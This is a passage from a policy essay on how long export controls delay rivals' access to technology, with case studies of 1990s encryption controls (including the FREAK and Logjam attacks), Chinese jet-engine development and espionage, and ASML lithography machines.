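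How long a lead lasts also depends on how many units the buyer needs and how quickly the production equipment becomes obsolete. A navy needs only a few propellers a year, and a well-made milling machine can cut them for a long time, so a single successful diversion can end a lead in propellers. Chips are useful in very large numbers, and the equipment for making them goes out of date with each generation, so the buyer has to repeat the diversion every few years. The National Academies panel made the same distinction in general terms, saying that losing a few units of most products has little military importance, but a few keystone machines can give the buyer the means to produce many other things.

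Even after the sale, the Soviet Union could not build such machines itself. Kongsberg's computer specialists had to install the controls in Leningrad, and the buyers signed a five-year service agreement. Soviet engineers could study the machines in use, but to build their own they would have had to develop the precision parts, electronics and software. Until they did, the shipyard would have to return to foreign suppliers to deal with wear or a serious breakdown.

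## Encryption software in the 1990s

The Soviet Union could use its Toshiba milling machines but could not make more of them. Copying encryption software, by contrast, takes almost no time or money, and the same is true of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The reproduction time *r* in the formula *a* + *r* is therefore close to zero, and a control can only lengthen *a*, the time until the first copy gets out.

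Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. It was almost entirely a military technology after the Second World War. By the 1990s companies needed it to do business over the internet, while American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

### A munition with a key-length limit

The United States put encryption on its Munitions List, alongside weapons. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose access to foreign communications even with the controls. The government was therefore trying to gain time, so it is fair to judge the policy by how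 much time it gained.

A company that wanted to export a munition needed the State Department's approval. The department could take as long as it liked, and no court could review a refusal. For dual-use goods, the law required the Commerce Department to consider whether foreign firms sold an equivalent. The State Department did not have to consider this, so it could block a sale even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere, as Diffie and Landau (2005) point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. Diffie helped invent modern cryptography, but he and Landau both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, which stood to gain from looser rules.

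The controls had exceptions for banks, foreign branches of American companies and products that only checked a user's identity. The most important exception came in 1992, when the government agreed to quick approval for mass-market software that used either of two permitted encryption methods with keys of no more than 40 bits.

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker who knows no shortcut tries them one after another. For a 40-bit key there are

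2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 needed about a month to crack such a key, which works out at roughly 420,000 tries a second. A thousand of those computers would have finished in 43 minutes. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys and therefore the work. A 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long as a 40-bit key, which is about 5,500 years on one such computer and five and a half years on a thousand.

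Computers also get faster, so a key that is safe now may not be safe later. According to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), seven experts hired by a software industry group recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for twenty years. The 15-bit difference implies that attackers' computing power doubles about every sixteen months. The 40-bit limit was 35 bits below the experts' minimum, so an exported product took about one 34-billionth as much work to crack as one that met the minimum.

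The same agreement set a limit of 512 bits for public keys, which two computers use to agree on a secret key. The doubling rule does not apply to public keys, so this limit was less generous than it looks beside the 40-bit limit. In RSA, the most common system, the key contains the product of two large prime numbers. An attacker has to find the two primes, and mathematicians know much faster ways to do so than trying every possibility. Researchers first broke a 512-bit RSA key in 1999.

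### How strong encryption got out

The ideas were public long before the 1992 agreement. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit method from IBM, for its own unclassified information. Around the same time, academics published the first public-key methods. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on such research, but the committee suggested only that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers. According to Diffie and Landau, the government then gave up on controlling research and used export rules to control products.

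In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer new to cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email. It combined several well-known methods and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated him for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not challenge the book, although a reader abroad could scan the pages and use a compiler to turn the code into a working program.

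The later rules made this odd distinction explicit. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), they exempted source code on paper but covered the same code on a floppy disk, although officials reserved the right to restrict print that a machine could scan easily. Posting code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export, as did giving it to a foreign national inside the United States. This last principle returned in June 2026, when the US government required an AI developer to get licences before giving any foreign national access to its most advanced models, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

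Daniel Bernstein challenged these rules in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had noticed that the government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that nobody can reverse. He wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages, to show that anyone could turn such a function into an encryption system. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that he needed a licence for the program, a set of instructions in English and the academic paper that explained the idea. It dropped the requirement for the paper in 1995, after he had sued.

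In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence restrained speech before publication. The Constitution allows such restraints only with strict safeguards, and these rules had almost none. Officials could refuse a licence for anything they thought contrary to the national interest, no deadline applied once a case went to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The judges stressed that they were not holding that all software is speech, and they gave no opinion on object code, the compiled form that a computer runs.

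The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool, since most people who download an encryption program want to keep messages secret and have no interest in any idea it expresses. A federal court in Ohio had taken this view in a similar case in 1998. The legal question was hard because source code is both expression and a tool. The same text explains a method to a specialist and, after a few keystrokes, lets everyone else use it. The appeals court never settled the matter. It withdrew the opinion later in 1999, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, and the government loosened the rules before the judges could rehear the case.

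### Encryption products made abroad

Foreign programmers could write their own encryption software from published methods, so they did not need to smuggle American software. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, tried to count the foreign products. They started with a security company's database, kept from April 1993 to December 1997, which listed 656 of them. They then spent three weeks looking for more by posting requests on internet forums and mailing lists, reading trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the web.

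The researchers found 805 products from 35 countries. The United Kingdom had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 products, about a fifth, used methods the researchers classed as strong, meaning stronger than 56-bit DES. The most common of these was Triple DES, which applies DES three times and appeared in 123 products. IDEA, a Swiss method with 128-bit keys, appeared in 54.

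The survey shows that strong encryption was available outside the United States, but it is weaker evidence of how fast the foreign industry was growing. The new total equals the old 656 products plus 149 additions, so it reflects no removals in a year and a half, although some products had probably left the market. Some additions may have been older products that earlier searches had missed. The researchers judged foreign and American products to be of similar average quality but did not report a systematic test. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work.

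A count of products also doesn't measure how many people used them. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, concluded that American software still dominated world markets. It added that some foreign products were less secure than advertised, and that customers had no good way to tell. The two agencies had reasons to play down foreign competition, but American dominance is compatible with the existence of 805 foreign products.

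Some foreign firms profited directly from the gap the controls created. Baltimore Technologies, an Anglo-Irish company, sold a program that rerouted traffic from 40-bit American browsers through its own 128-bit encryption. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, did something similar for banks. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a US government advisory committee, and encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had given it a way into a much larger business. Foreign suppliers later also filled the gap when Washington restricted satellites.

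By the end of the decade the United States had little or no lead in the underlying science. When the government invited proposals in 1997 for a successor to DES, ten of the fifteen candidates came from abroad.

### The retreat from 1996 to 2000

The government loosened the rules in stages:

| Date | What companies could export more easily |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | Products with keys of up to 56 bits, for two years, if the maker planned to add key recovery; key-recovery products of any strength |
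| 1998 | 56-bit products without a key-recovery plan; products of any strength for banks, insurers, health care and online commerce in selected countries |
| January 2000 | Products of any strength for most customers, after a government review |

The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* describes a 1996 export condition that required manufacturers to submit a plan for adding key recovery, a spare way to obtain the encryption key that police or intelligence agencies could use. The requirement gave foreign rivals another selling point. Cybernetica, an Estonian firm, advertised strong encryption with "no backdoors", and American companies complained that buyers now suspected all their products of containing backdoors.

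Congress considered a bill that set a simpler test. A sponsor told a U.S. Senate hearing that it would allow the immediate export of strong encryption whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in 1999, but it went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

The administration announced its main concession in September 1999, four months after the Bernstein ruling and three months after Hoffman presented the survey to Congress. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* suggests that it "arguably" led to changes in the rules, but the university is describing its own project, and industry had been pressing for looser rules for years. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* from the Bureau of Export Administration, later renamed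 BIS, lists the controls that remained, including a review before sale, reports after export, and a licence process for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

### What the controls delayed

Export controls on encryption had much more effect on the products most people used than on the spread of ideas or programs. They did almost nothing to stop the ideas, which had been in print since the 1970s. They were little better at stopping programs, since PGP spread over the internet and foreign companies wrote their own. But building a program into a product that ordinary people would use safely took additional skill, and most people used products made by a few large American companies, which obeyed the law. The controls are usually described as a failure because anyone who wanted strong encryption could get it, but this overlooks their effect on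 those products.

According to Diffie and Landau, export controls led many American computer companies to sell weak encryption everywhere, including in the United States. A typical company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. Making a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive, and the two versions had to work together. Foreign customers who knew about the stronger version would also know that theirs was inferior. Adding encryption to a finished product rarely worked well. Netscape and Microsoft were partial exceptions, since they made separate export versions of their browsers.

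Campaigners who opposed the controls also thought they worked, even though saying so weakened any argument that the policy was futile. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) called the controls "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption".

For an intelligence agency, weak defaults may have mattered more than the availability of PGP. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. When few people encrypt, an encrypted message stands out and the agency can keep it for closer study, so a terrorist who used PGP in 1995 had good encryption but also attracted attention. If many people encrypt, even with 40-bit keys, the agency records more messages than it can process.

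Export controls probably delayed the spread of encryption by a few years. Encrypted web browsing began only in the mid-1990s and the main restrictions ended in January 2000, so the delay for new browsers cannot have been much more than five years. It was probably shorter, because encryption would have spread slowly anyway. Companies had to pay for it in advance, and most of the benefit came only once nearly everyone used it. Even after the rules changed, Diffie and Landau judged that encryption protected only a "minuscule" fraction of the world's communications. The controls may have caused almost no delay for a foreign army or a well-organised criminal group, which could choose its own software.

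### Weak modes that outlived the rules

The controls also caused harm that appeared fifteen years after they ended. Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects connections to web addresses beginning with "https". At the start of each connection, the browser offers a list of encryption methods and the server picks one. To comply with the export rules, the designers of TLS and its predecessor included deliberately weak "export-grade" methods with 512-bit public keys. A revised version of TLS dropped these methods after the rules changed, but many programmers and website operators kept them so that old software would still work.

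Most experts thought the remaining support for export-grade encryption was harmless. Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) lists their reasons: a modern browser and server would choose stronger encryption, almost no servers still offered export-grade methods, and breaking a 512-bit key for every connection would take too much work. In 2015 researchers showed that all three assumptions were wrong.

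*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes the first attack, called FREAK. An attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a website intercepts the browser's request and changes it to ask for export-grade encryption. The server sends a 512-bit key. The browser should reject this key because it didn't ask for one, but many browsers had a programming error that made them accept it. The attacker breaks the key and can then read and alter the traffic between the browser and the website. More than a quarter of secure web servers still supported export-grade keys, and many reused the same key for days, so an attacker had to break it only once, which took a few hours on rented computers. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers spent about $100 to break the key of the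 NSA's website. They could insert content into the site but did not get into the agency's network.

Logjam, the second attack, targeted the Diffie-Hellman exchange, another way of agreeing on a key, in which both sides do calculations with a shared prime number. The export-grade version used 512-bit primes, and most servers that supported it used one of the same two primes. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) did a week of computing on each of these two primes and could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. The attack worked on 8.4 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular web domains.

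The export rules contributed more to Logjam than to FREAK. FREAK required a browser bug as well as a weak server key. Logjam worked even against browsers that implemented TLS correctly, because the server's signed message did not show whether its key was export-grade. In both cases, though, website operators had fifteen years to disable the weak methods. Adrian and colleagues point out that the original key sizes were meant to be breakable only by the NSA. That advantage disappeared as computers and mathematical methods improved, while the weak code stayed in use.

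The research behind FREAK also shows how hard it is to deploy encryption safely even when everyone has the code. Beurdouche and colleagues tested eight widely available TLS programs and found serious errors in six. Several of the errors were unrelated to export rules. In one Java program, an attacker could impersonate any website by skipping most of the opening messages, and the browser or other client would then send its data unencrypted. Errors also spread through copied code, as when two programs derived from OpenSSL, the best-known free version of TLS, inherited its FREAK flaw until their maintainers fixed it.

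## Jet engines and knowledge that is hard to copy

Jet engines are among the hardest technologies to copy, whereas anyone can copy an encryption program in seconds. China bought a British engine production line in 1976, has taken foreign engines apart for decades and has tried to obtain through spying what it could not buy. Its own engines still enter service a decade or two after comparable Western ones. In the formula *a* + *r*, China's *a* was often short because it could get specimens early. Most of the lag came from *r*, the time it needed to reproduce them.

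### Inside the turbine

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, a set of bladed wheels that drives the compressor. Modern fighters and airliners use turbofans, in which the turbine also drives a fan at the front. Hotter gas produces more thrust from an engine of the same size, so manufacturers have raised the temperature for decades. In recent engines the gas reaches the turbine at around 1,600 °C, although the nickel alloys in the blades melt at roughly 1,350 °C. The blades also spin so fast that each one pulls on its root with a force of several tonnes. Under that load the hot metal slowly stretches, a process called creep, until the blade rubs against the casing or breaks.

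Better alloys help, but each improvement brings a new problem. Aakash recounts in *Why Jet Engines Aren’t “Made In China”* that metallurgists doubled the content of rhenium, a rare metal, so that blades could run hotter. The new alloy became brittle under load, so they had to add ruthenium, an even rarer metal that comes from South African platinum mines.

The casting process is harder to copy than the alloy's composition. A foundry makes a wax model of the blade around a ceramic core shaped like the cooling channels. It coats the wax with a ceramic shell, melts the wax out and pours in molten alloy under vacuum. Metal normally solidifies as many small crystals, and older turbine blades tended to crack along the boundaries between them. To grow a single crystal, the foundry draws the mould out of the furnace's hot zone at a few millimetres a minute, so the metal solidifies from the bottom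 up. Several crystals start to form at the base, but a narrow spiral passage lets only one grow into the blade. Chemicals then dissolve the core, leaving the channels. If the temperature is slightly wrong, a stray crystal forms, and if the core shifts by a fraction of a millimetre, one wall comes out too thin.

In the engine, air from the compressor flows through the channels and out of small holes, forming a cooler film over the blade. A thin ceramic coating adds further protection. Engineers rate the cooling by how far it brings the metal temperature (Tm) down from that of the gas (Tg) towards that of the cooling air (Tc):

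effectiveness = (Tg − Tm) / (Tg − Tc)

A small shortfall in cooling greatly reduces either a blade's life or the engine's power. Suppose the gas is at 1,600 °C, the cooling air is at 650 °C, and the metal can withstand 1,050 °C. The blade then needs a cooling effectiveness of 550 / 950, or 0.58. If a rival achieves only 0.50, its blades run at 1,125 °C at the same gas temperature. By a common rule of thumb, thirty extra degrees halve a blade's life, so these blades would last less than a fifth as long. The rival could instead lower the gas temperature to 1,450 °C and give up thrust.

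A copier who cuts open a purchased blade can measure the alloy and the channels, but can't tell how fast the foundry drew the mould, how it kept the core in place or how many blades it threw away. Making a few good blades is also much easier than making thousands. Quwa's *Private Chinese company reportedly capable of producing single-crystal turbine blades* (2017) relates that Chinese institutes had cast single crystals in small numbers for years before state television announced that a private company in Chengdu could mass-produce the blades. The American engine maker Pratt & Whitney had put such blades into airliner engines in 1982.

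Even good parts take years to prove reliable. Running one engine for 20,000 hours without a break takes 2.3 years. Engineers can shorten the test by running the engine harder than an airline would, but if a flaw appears late, they have to cast new blades and run another long test.

### British and Russian engines

With the British government's approval, Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make the Spey, a fighter engine. Both sides expected China to start production in about ten years. It took more than thirty, according to *Powering Proliferation*, a study of the engine market for CSIS by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues. Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano call the acquisition "painstaking and at times baffling" in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (2019).

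The United States and Western Europe stopped selling arms to China after the Tiananmen Square massacre of June 1989. Each European country interpreted the ban for itself, and Britain read it loosely enough to keep exporting Spey components for a time. The British government told critics in the House of Commons that it weighed the risk of reverse engineering before granting a licence.

Russia soon became the main supplier. The Soviet Union had refused for decades to sell China weapons, but its collapse left Russian engine makers short of money. In 1992 the two governments signed an agreement on military technology. Russia later licensed China to build the Su-27 fighter and supplied whole assembly lines, and Russian engineers advised in the Chinese factories. But the Su-27's engines came from Russia ready-made, so assembling the aircraft taught Chinese workers little about turbines. China's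 imports of that engine, the AL-31F, rose from four in 2001 to 45 a year by 2011, according to Holderness and colleagues.

The availability of engines from Russia undid much of the embargo's military effect. China's J-10 and J-20 fighters both entered service with Russian engines. But most Russian fighter engines are similar in reliability and service life to American engines from the Cold War, so China could not match the newest Western engines by buying Russian ones.

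### Three Chinese engines and their lags

China began work on the WS-10, a fighter engine in the class of the AL-31F, around 1986. Holderness and colleagues trace the engine to the Russian technology in the Su-27, while others trace it to the CFM56, a Franco-American airliner engine. Chinese media reported that factories in China built 266 WS-10s for the J-11 fighter between 2010 and 2012, so 2010 is a reasonable date for when the engine entered service in quantity. Its advertised thrust of 27,000 to 31,000 pounds is close to that of General Electric's F110, which the US Air Force began flying in 1986.

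The WS-15 is the intended engine for China's J-20 fighter. Work began in the late 1990s, and a Chinese expert announced that it had flown on the fighter in 2022. Its closest Western counterpart is the F119 of the American F-22, in service since 2005. Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, reports that two of the improved J-20As flew at an air-show rehearsal on 4 December 2026 with WS-10-series engines. He could not establish how many aircraft in regular service, if any, use the WS-15. The WS-15's development may still be in trouble, or the air force may consider the latest WS-10 good enough. The best WS-10s reportedly reach 32,000 to 35,000 pounds of thrust, against at least 36,000 for WS-15 prototypes and a goal of 40,000.

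The WS-15's extra thrust would let the J-20 cruise faster than sound without afterburners, which burn fuel very quickly by injecting it behind the turbine. According to Li (2026), in *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A*, a Chinese military commentator says the fighter's current domestic engines already allow this. If the commentator is right, the WS-15 matters less than its long development suggests, but the report comes from a writer for a state newspaper.

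China is developing an airliner engine, the CJ-1000A, for the C919, a single-aisle jet made by the state manufacturer Comac. The C919 now flies with the LEAP-1C, made by CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and the French firm Safran. The CJ-1000A has completed most of its certification tests, and the Chinese regulator may approve it in 2027 or 2028, according to Yu (2026), in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, an article on the Chinese news site Guancha. The tests include high-altitude flight, icing, water ingestion and bird strikes. Comac must then flight-test the engine on the C919 and show that it suits the wing, structure and flight controls, because regulators treat a change of engine as a major redesign. Airlines could therefore plausibly begin flying with it in about 2030.

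A follower's engine lags the leader's by the number of years the follower started after the leader, plus any extra years it took to develop the engine.

| Chinese engine | Western engine | Lag | From a later start | From slower development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WS-10 (about 1986 to 2010) | F110 (1979 to 1986) | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| WS-15 (about 1998 to 2026 or later) | F119 (1983 to 2005) | at least 21 | 15 | at least 6 |
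| CJ-1000A (about 2009 to 2030) | LEAP (2008 to 2016) | about 14 | 1 | 13 |

The start dates are rough, since companies often study an engine for years before a government pays for it. The F110 reused the core of an existing bomber engine, so its seven years understate how long a new design takes. The F119 took 22 years even in the United States, and most of the WS-15's lag so far comes from China's late start.

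The CJ-1000A shows that China could design and assemble a modern jet engine fairly soon after the West, but that making it safe and durable took much longer. The engine first ran in May 2018, less than five years after the LEAP. The LEAP reached its first airline three years after its first run, while the CJ-1000A will have taken nine or ten years just to obtain approval.

Entry into service doesn't close the gap in quality either. Soon after the WS-15's first flight, Holderness and colleagues estimated that Chinese engines last at most a quarter as long as Western ones. An air force with such engines needs more spares and maintenance to fly the same hours. The CJ-1000A is designed to burn 7 percent less fuel than the LEAP-1C, according to Yu, but it will take years of airline service to show whether it meets that target.

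### What spies could and could not bring back

From at least 2013, Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, targeted employees of foreign aviation companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes his methods. He used false names and front companies, and paid experts to lecture at Chinese universities. While his colleagues took the guests to dinner, others copied data from the computers in the guests' hotel rooms. He also directed an insider at a French engine maker's plant in China to put malware on a visiting employee's laptop to get into the company's network in France.

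Xu's best-known target was GE Aviation's fan module, which is made from composites, light layers of fibre and resin. A GE engineer gave a paid talk in China in 2017, and the FBI then took over the correspondence with Xu in the engineer's name. When Xu asked for design information in January 2018, he received a two-page document that GE had approved. He then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer and arranged to meet the engineer in Belgium, where police arrested Xu that April. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in 2021, and he received twenty years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that an appeals court had upheld the sentence, but he served only a small part of it before President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*).

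The GE operation shows what Chinese industry thought it lacked, but not what China would have done with the real designs, because the FBI controlled what Xu received. Xu wanted files, but he also brought experts to China to talk to engineers, which suggests that his clients knew documents were not enough. A lecture and a few questions still convey far less than years of joint work. Hiring experienced people, as Chinese firms have done with former ASML engineers, conveys more than a lecture.

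American courts also convicted Xiaoqing Zheng for his part in stealing trade secrets about turbine seals. Holderness and colleagues judge that China has not yet used its stolen engine data successfully. They quote David Markov of the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, who thinks many Chinese engineers and managers lack the apprenticeships and long specialist careers that build the necessary know-how. China's continuing lag fits this explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that the spies seldom obtained the most useful files. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes.

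### Five weeks without engines for the C919

At the end of May 2025, during a trade dispute, the United States suspended licences to sell aircraft parts, including the LEAP-1C engine, to Comac (Goytia, 2025, *US Halts Aviation Exports to China's COMAC, Impacting C919 Plans*). Washington could block the whole engine without France's agreement by withholding the American half, because GE makes the core, which contains the compressor, the combustion chamber and the hottest turbine wheels.

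Most of the C919's airframe is Chinese, but only one engine model was approved for the aircraft, so Comac had no replacement. Even if the CJ-1000A had received its certificate that week, Comac would have had to test and certify the aircraft again with the new engine before any airline could fly passengers on it.

The suspension ended on 3 July, when Washington told GE it could resume shipments. Reuters' *GE Allowed to Resume Jet Engine Shipments to China* (2025) describes this as part of a deal in which China resumed deliveries of rare-earth magnets. Although China could not make the engine, it controlled a supply of magnets that American industry could not quickly replace. How long a government can keep a control in place therefore depends partly on what the other side can withhold in return.

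The trade publication AVweb expected the suspension to have no significant effect on C919 production, while an aviation consultant told UNB (2025), a Bangladeshi news agency, that trade friction had "directly affected" deliveries. Comac delivered 15 of the aircraft in 2025, according to the South China Morning Post, after first aiming for 75. Gulf Times (2025) reported that Comac had cut the target to 25 during the year and had delivered 13 in 2024. Deliveries thus barely changed from 2024, when there was no suspension, and Comac delivered only three aircraft in the first quarter of 2026, when engines were available again. The five-week suspension may have reduced deliveries in 2025, but it cannot explain most of the shortfall of 60 aircraft.

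The suspension was too short to preserve a lead in engines. It probably did more to motivate China, since analysts cited by AVweb expected the country to speed up work on its own engine. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base, gave a similar reason for the CJ-1000A. According to Yu, he said China wanted a secure supply and more choice for its airlines, and did not need the CJ-1000A to replace every imported engine.

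### How much time the controls added

The 1989 embargo cannot have caused the late start of the WS-10, which was already under way. It also had little to do with the later start dates, because losing a supplier normally gives a country a reason to begin sooner. Any delay it caused must therefore have come from slower development. The extra development time in the table is 17 years for the WS-10, at least 6 for the WS-15 and about 13 for the CJ-1000A. These figures are upper limits on the embargo's effect, since Chinese engineers would have been slower than experienced Western ones anyway.

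The Spey project suggests that they would have been much slower. The engine's owner willingly sold the machinery and the know-how, and no Western arms embargo applied for the first thirteen years, yet the project still ran more than twenty years over schedule. The comparison is imperfect because China in 1976 was poor and had just come through the Cultural Revolution, which closed universities and scattered their staff. A Chinese firm with the same help in 2000 would surely have needed less time.

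Engine manufacturers would also have kept their methods secret without an embargo. American prosecutors stated that no other company in the world had been able to duplicate GE's fan module. They had reason to stress its value, but GE's competitors in Britain and the United States faced no embargo, and GE did not teach them how to make it. GE would hardly have taught a Chinese company that planned to compete with it. Chinese airlines could buy Western engines throughout these years, while Western export rules restricted the know-how for casting single-crystal blades and making cooling holes. The Bucy report had recommended this division between products and know-how, and for engines the rules largely restricted what manufacturers would have kept secret for their own profit.

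Cheung and colleagues make the best case for a larger effect. They argue that foreign technology, together with a growing ability to absorb it, did more to revive China's arms industry than reform, money or political attention did. Japanese and South Korean firms had caught up between the 1950s and the 1990s through contracts that gave them blueprints, access to manufacturing methods and staff exchanges. The embargo kept China's military engine makers from using that route, and the Russian alternative was older and less complete.

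Ship turbines resemble jet engines but are less demanding. Holderness and colleagues estimate a Chinese lag of about 15 years for ship turbines, against a historical 30 for aircraft engines. The shorter lag might reflect the easier technology, but China also had more access to foreign ship turbines, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. GE had sold China a few before 1989, and Ukraine later licensed one of its own designs to China, with know-how.

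Export controls seem most likely to have added a few years to each fighter engine's lag of more than twenty years. The figure would be much higher only if Western firms had been willing to teach China how to cast and cool turbine blades and the law had stopped them. Controls may have added almost no delay to the CJ-1000A, or even sped it up, if fear of losing the LEAP engine brought the programme extra money. Complexity, which Gilli and Gilli argue protects the leader, explains more of these lags than any export rule does.

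The embargo explains little of why China's position improved after about 2010, because it stayed in force throughout. Operating experience fits the timing better. China first used the WS-10 in large numbers on the J-11, which has two engines and can usually get home on one. Several years and hundreds of engines later, it put the WS-10 into the single-engine J-10, where an engine failure usually means losing the aircraft. A J-20 with Chinese engines appeared in public in 2021, four years after the fighter had entered service with Russian ones. By overhauling engines that came back from service, engineers learned which parts wore out first, which they could not have learned about their own engines by studying purchased ones.

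Money was necessary, and China spent billions of dollars. In 2016 it also moved its engine business out of the state aircraft manufacturer into a separate company, the Aero Engine Corporation of China, which now has about 72,000 employees. Yu describes a set of new test facilities for civil engines. But the WS-15 has taken more than a quarter of a century despite being a priority, and Holderness and colleagues conclude that a lack of knowledge has held China back more than a lack of resources. In 2017, a group of Chinese analysts blamed the lag on a strategy of imitating foreign engines rather than gradually building up technical knowledge.

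That knowledge grew as China trained more engineers, at home and through partnerships with Western universities. Some also came through legal business. Erickson (2011) warned that joint ventures with Western engine makers were already a significant channel for technology, and that shrinking Western defence budgets would push the companies further into such ventures.

The gap also narrowed partly because the leaders moved slowly. Since the F119, the United States has put only one new fighter engine into service, the F135, which powers the F-35. The LEAP airliner engine, introduced in 2016, is still among the most advanced of its size. CFM is developing an engine concept called RISE that should burn about a fifth less fuel, and Turbli, an aviation website, warns that China's CJ-1000A could enter service just as its Western competitors move on to newer engines.

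## Lithography machines

When the West stopped selling China military jet engines, Russia supplied them instead. China has no other supplier for the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The Dutch firm ASML makes every commercial EUV machine. In 2024 it also had 98.7 percent of the market for immersion DUV machines, the previous generation, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. How long controls on these machines can preserve a lead therefore depends mainly on how soon Chinese engineers can build their own.

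### How the machines print a pattern

A chip factory, or fab, coats a wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine shines light on a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and projects a smaller image of that pattern onto the photoresist. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) compares the process to developing a photograph. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer, and the fab repeats the cycle dozens of times.

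The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. In a row of evenly spaced lines, the narrowest line a machine can print has a width of

width = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus on the wafer. The factor k depends on the mask, the resist and other refinements, and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

The latest DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With air between the lens and the wafer, NA reaches about 0.93, so the narrowest possible line is 52 nanometres wide. Immersion machines fill the gap with very pure water, which raises NA to about 1.35 and lowers the limit to 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres (TrendForce, 2025), so even with an NA of 0.33, the limit is about 10 nanometres. Names such as "7 nm" are labels for generations of chips, and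 the finest wires on a 7 nm chip are about 20 nanometres wide. Of these machines, only EUV machines can print them in one exposure.

EUV light is very hard to make and use. Every second, a laser hits 50,000 drops of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres across, and turns them into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors in place of lenses. Even an excellent EUV mirror absorbs about 30 percent of the light, so after ten mirrors less than 3 percent is left (0.7¹⁰ = 0.028). The source therefore has to be very powerful, or each wafer takes too long to expose.

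### Multipatterning and its cost

An immersion machine can still make 7 nm chips through multipatterning, which builds one layer from several exposures. In the simplest version, the fab prints every second line, shifts the pattern slightly and prints the lines in between. The exposures have to line up almost perfectly. If the second set of lines is 5 nanometres off, gaps that should all be 20 nanometres wide alternate between 15 and 25. ASML's best immersion machines keep this error, called overlay, to about 2.5 nanometres.

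Each extra pass in multipatterning takes time on the most expensive machine in the fab and can introduce defects. Suppose a chip has twenty fine layers and each pass ruins 1 percent of the chips. With one pass per layer, 82 percent of the chips survive (0.99²⁰), while three passes per layer reduce that to 55 percent (0.99⁶⁰) and triple the lithography time for those layers. Real losses vary greatly between fabs, but both losses and lithography time increase with each generation of chips because more layers need more passes.

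Opinions differ on how far China can get this way. According to a report summarised by TrendForce, the method lowers yields, slows production and uses more energy, but China could still make enough chips with it to narrow the American lead in computing power. China is adding electricity supply about ten times as fast as the United States, which makes the extra energy less of an obstacle than it would be elsewhere, and state support helps Chinese chipmakers bear the extra cost. *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China’s Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Zeiss, the German optics company, doubts that production with such low yields is viable in the long run. Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, so it has an interest in that view.

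### Five thousand suppliers

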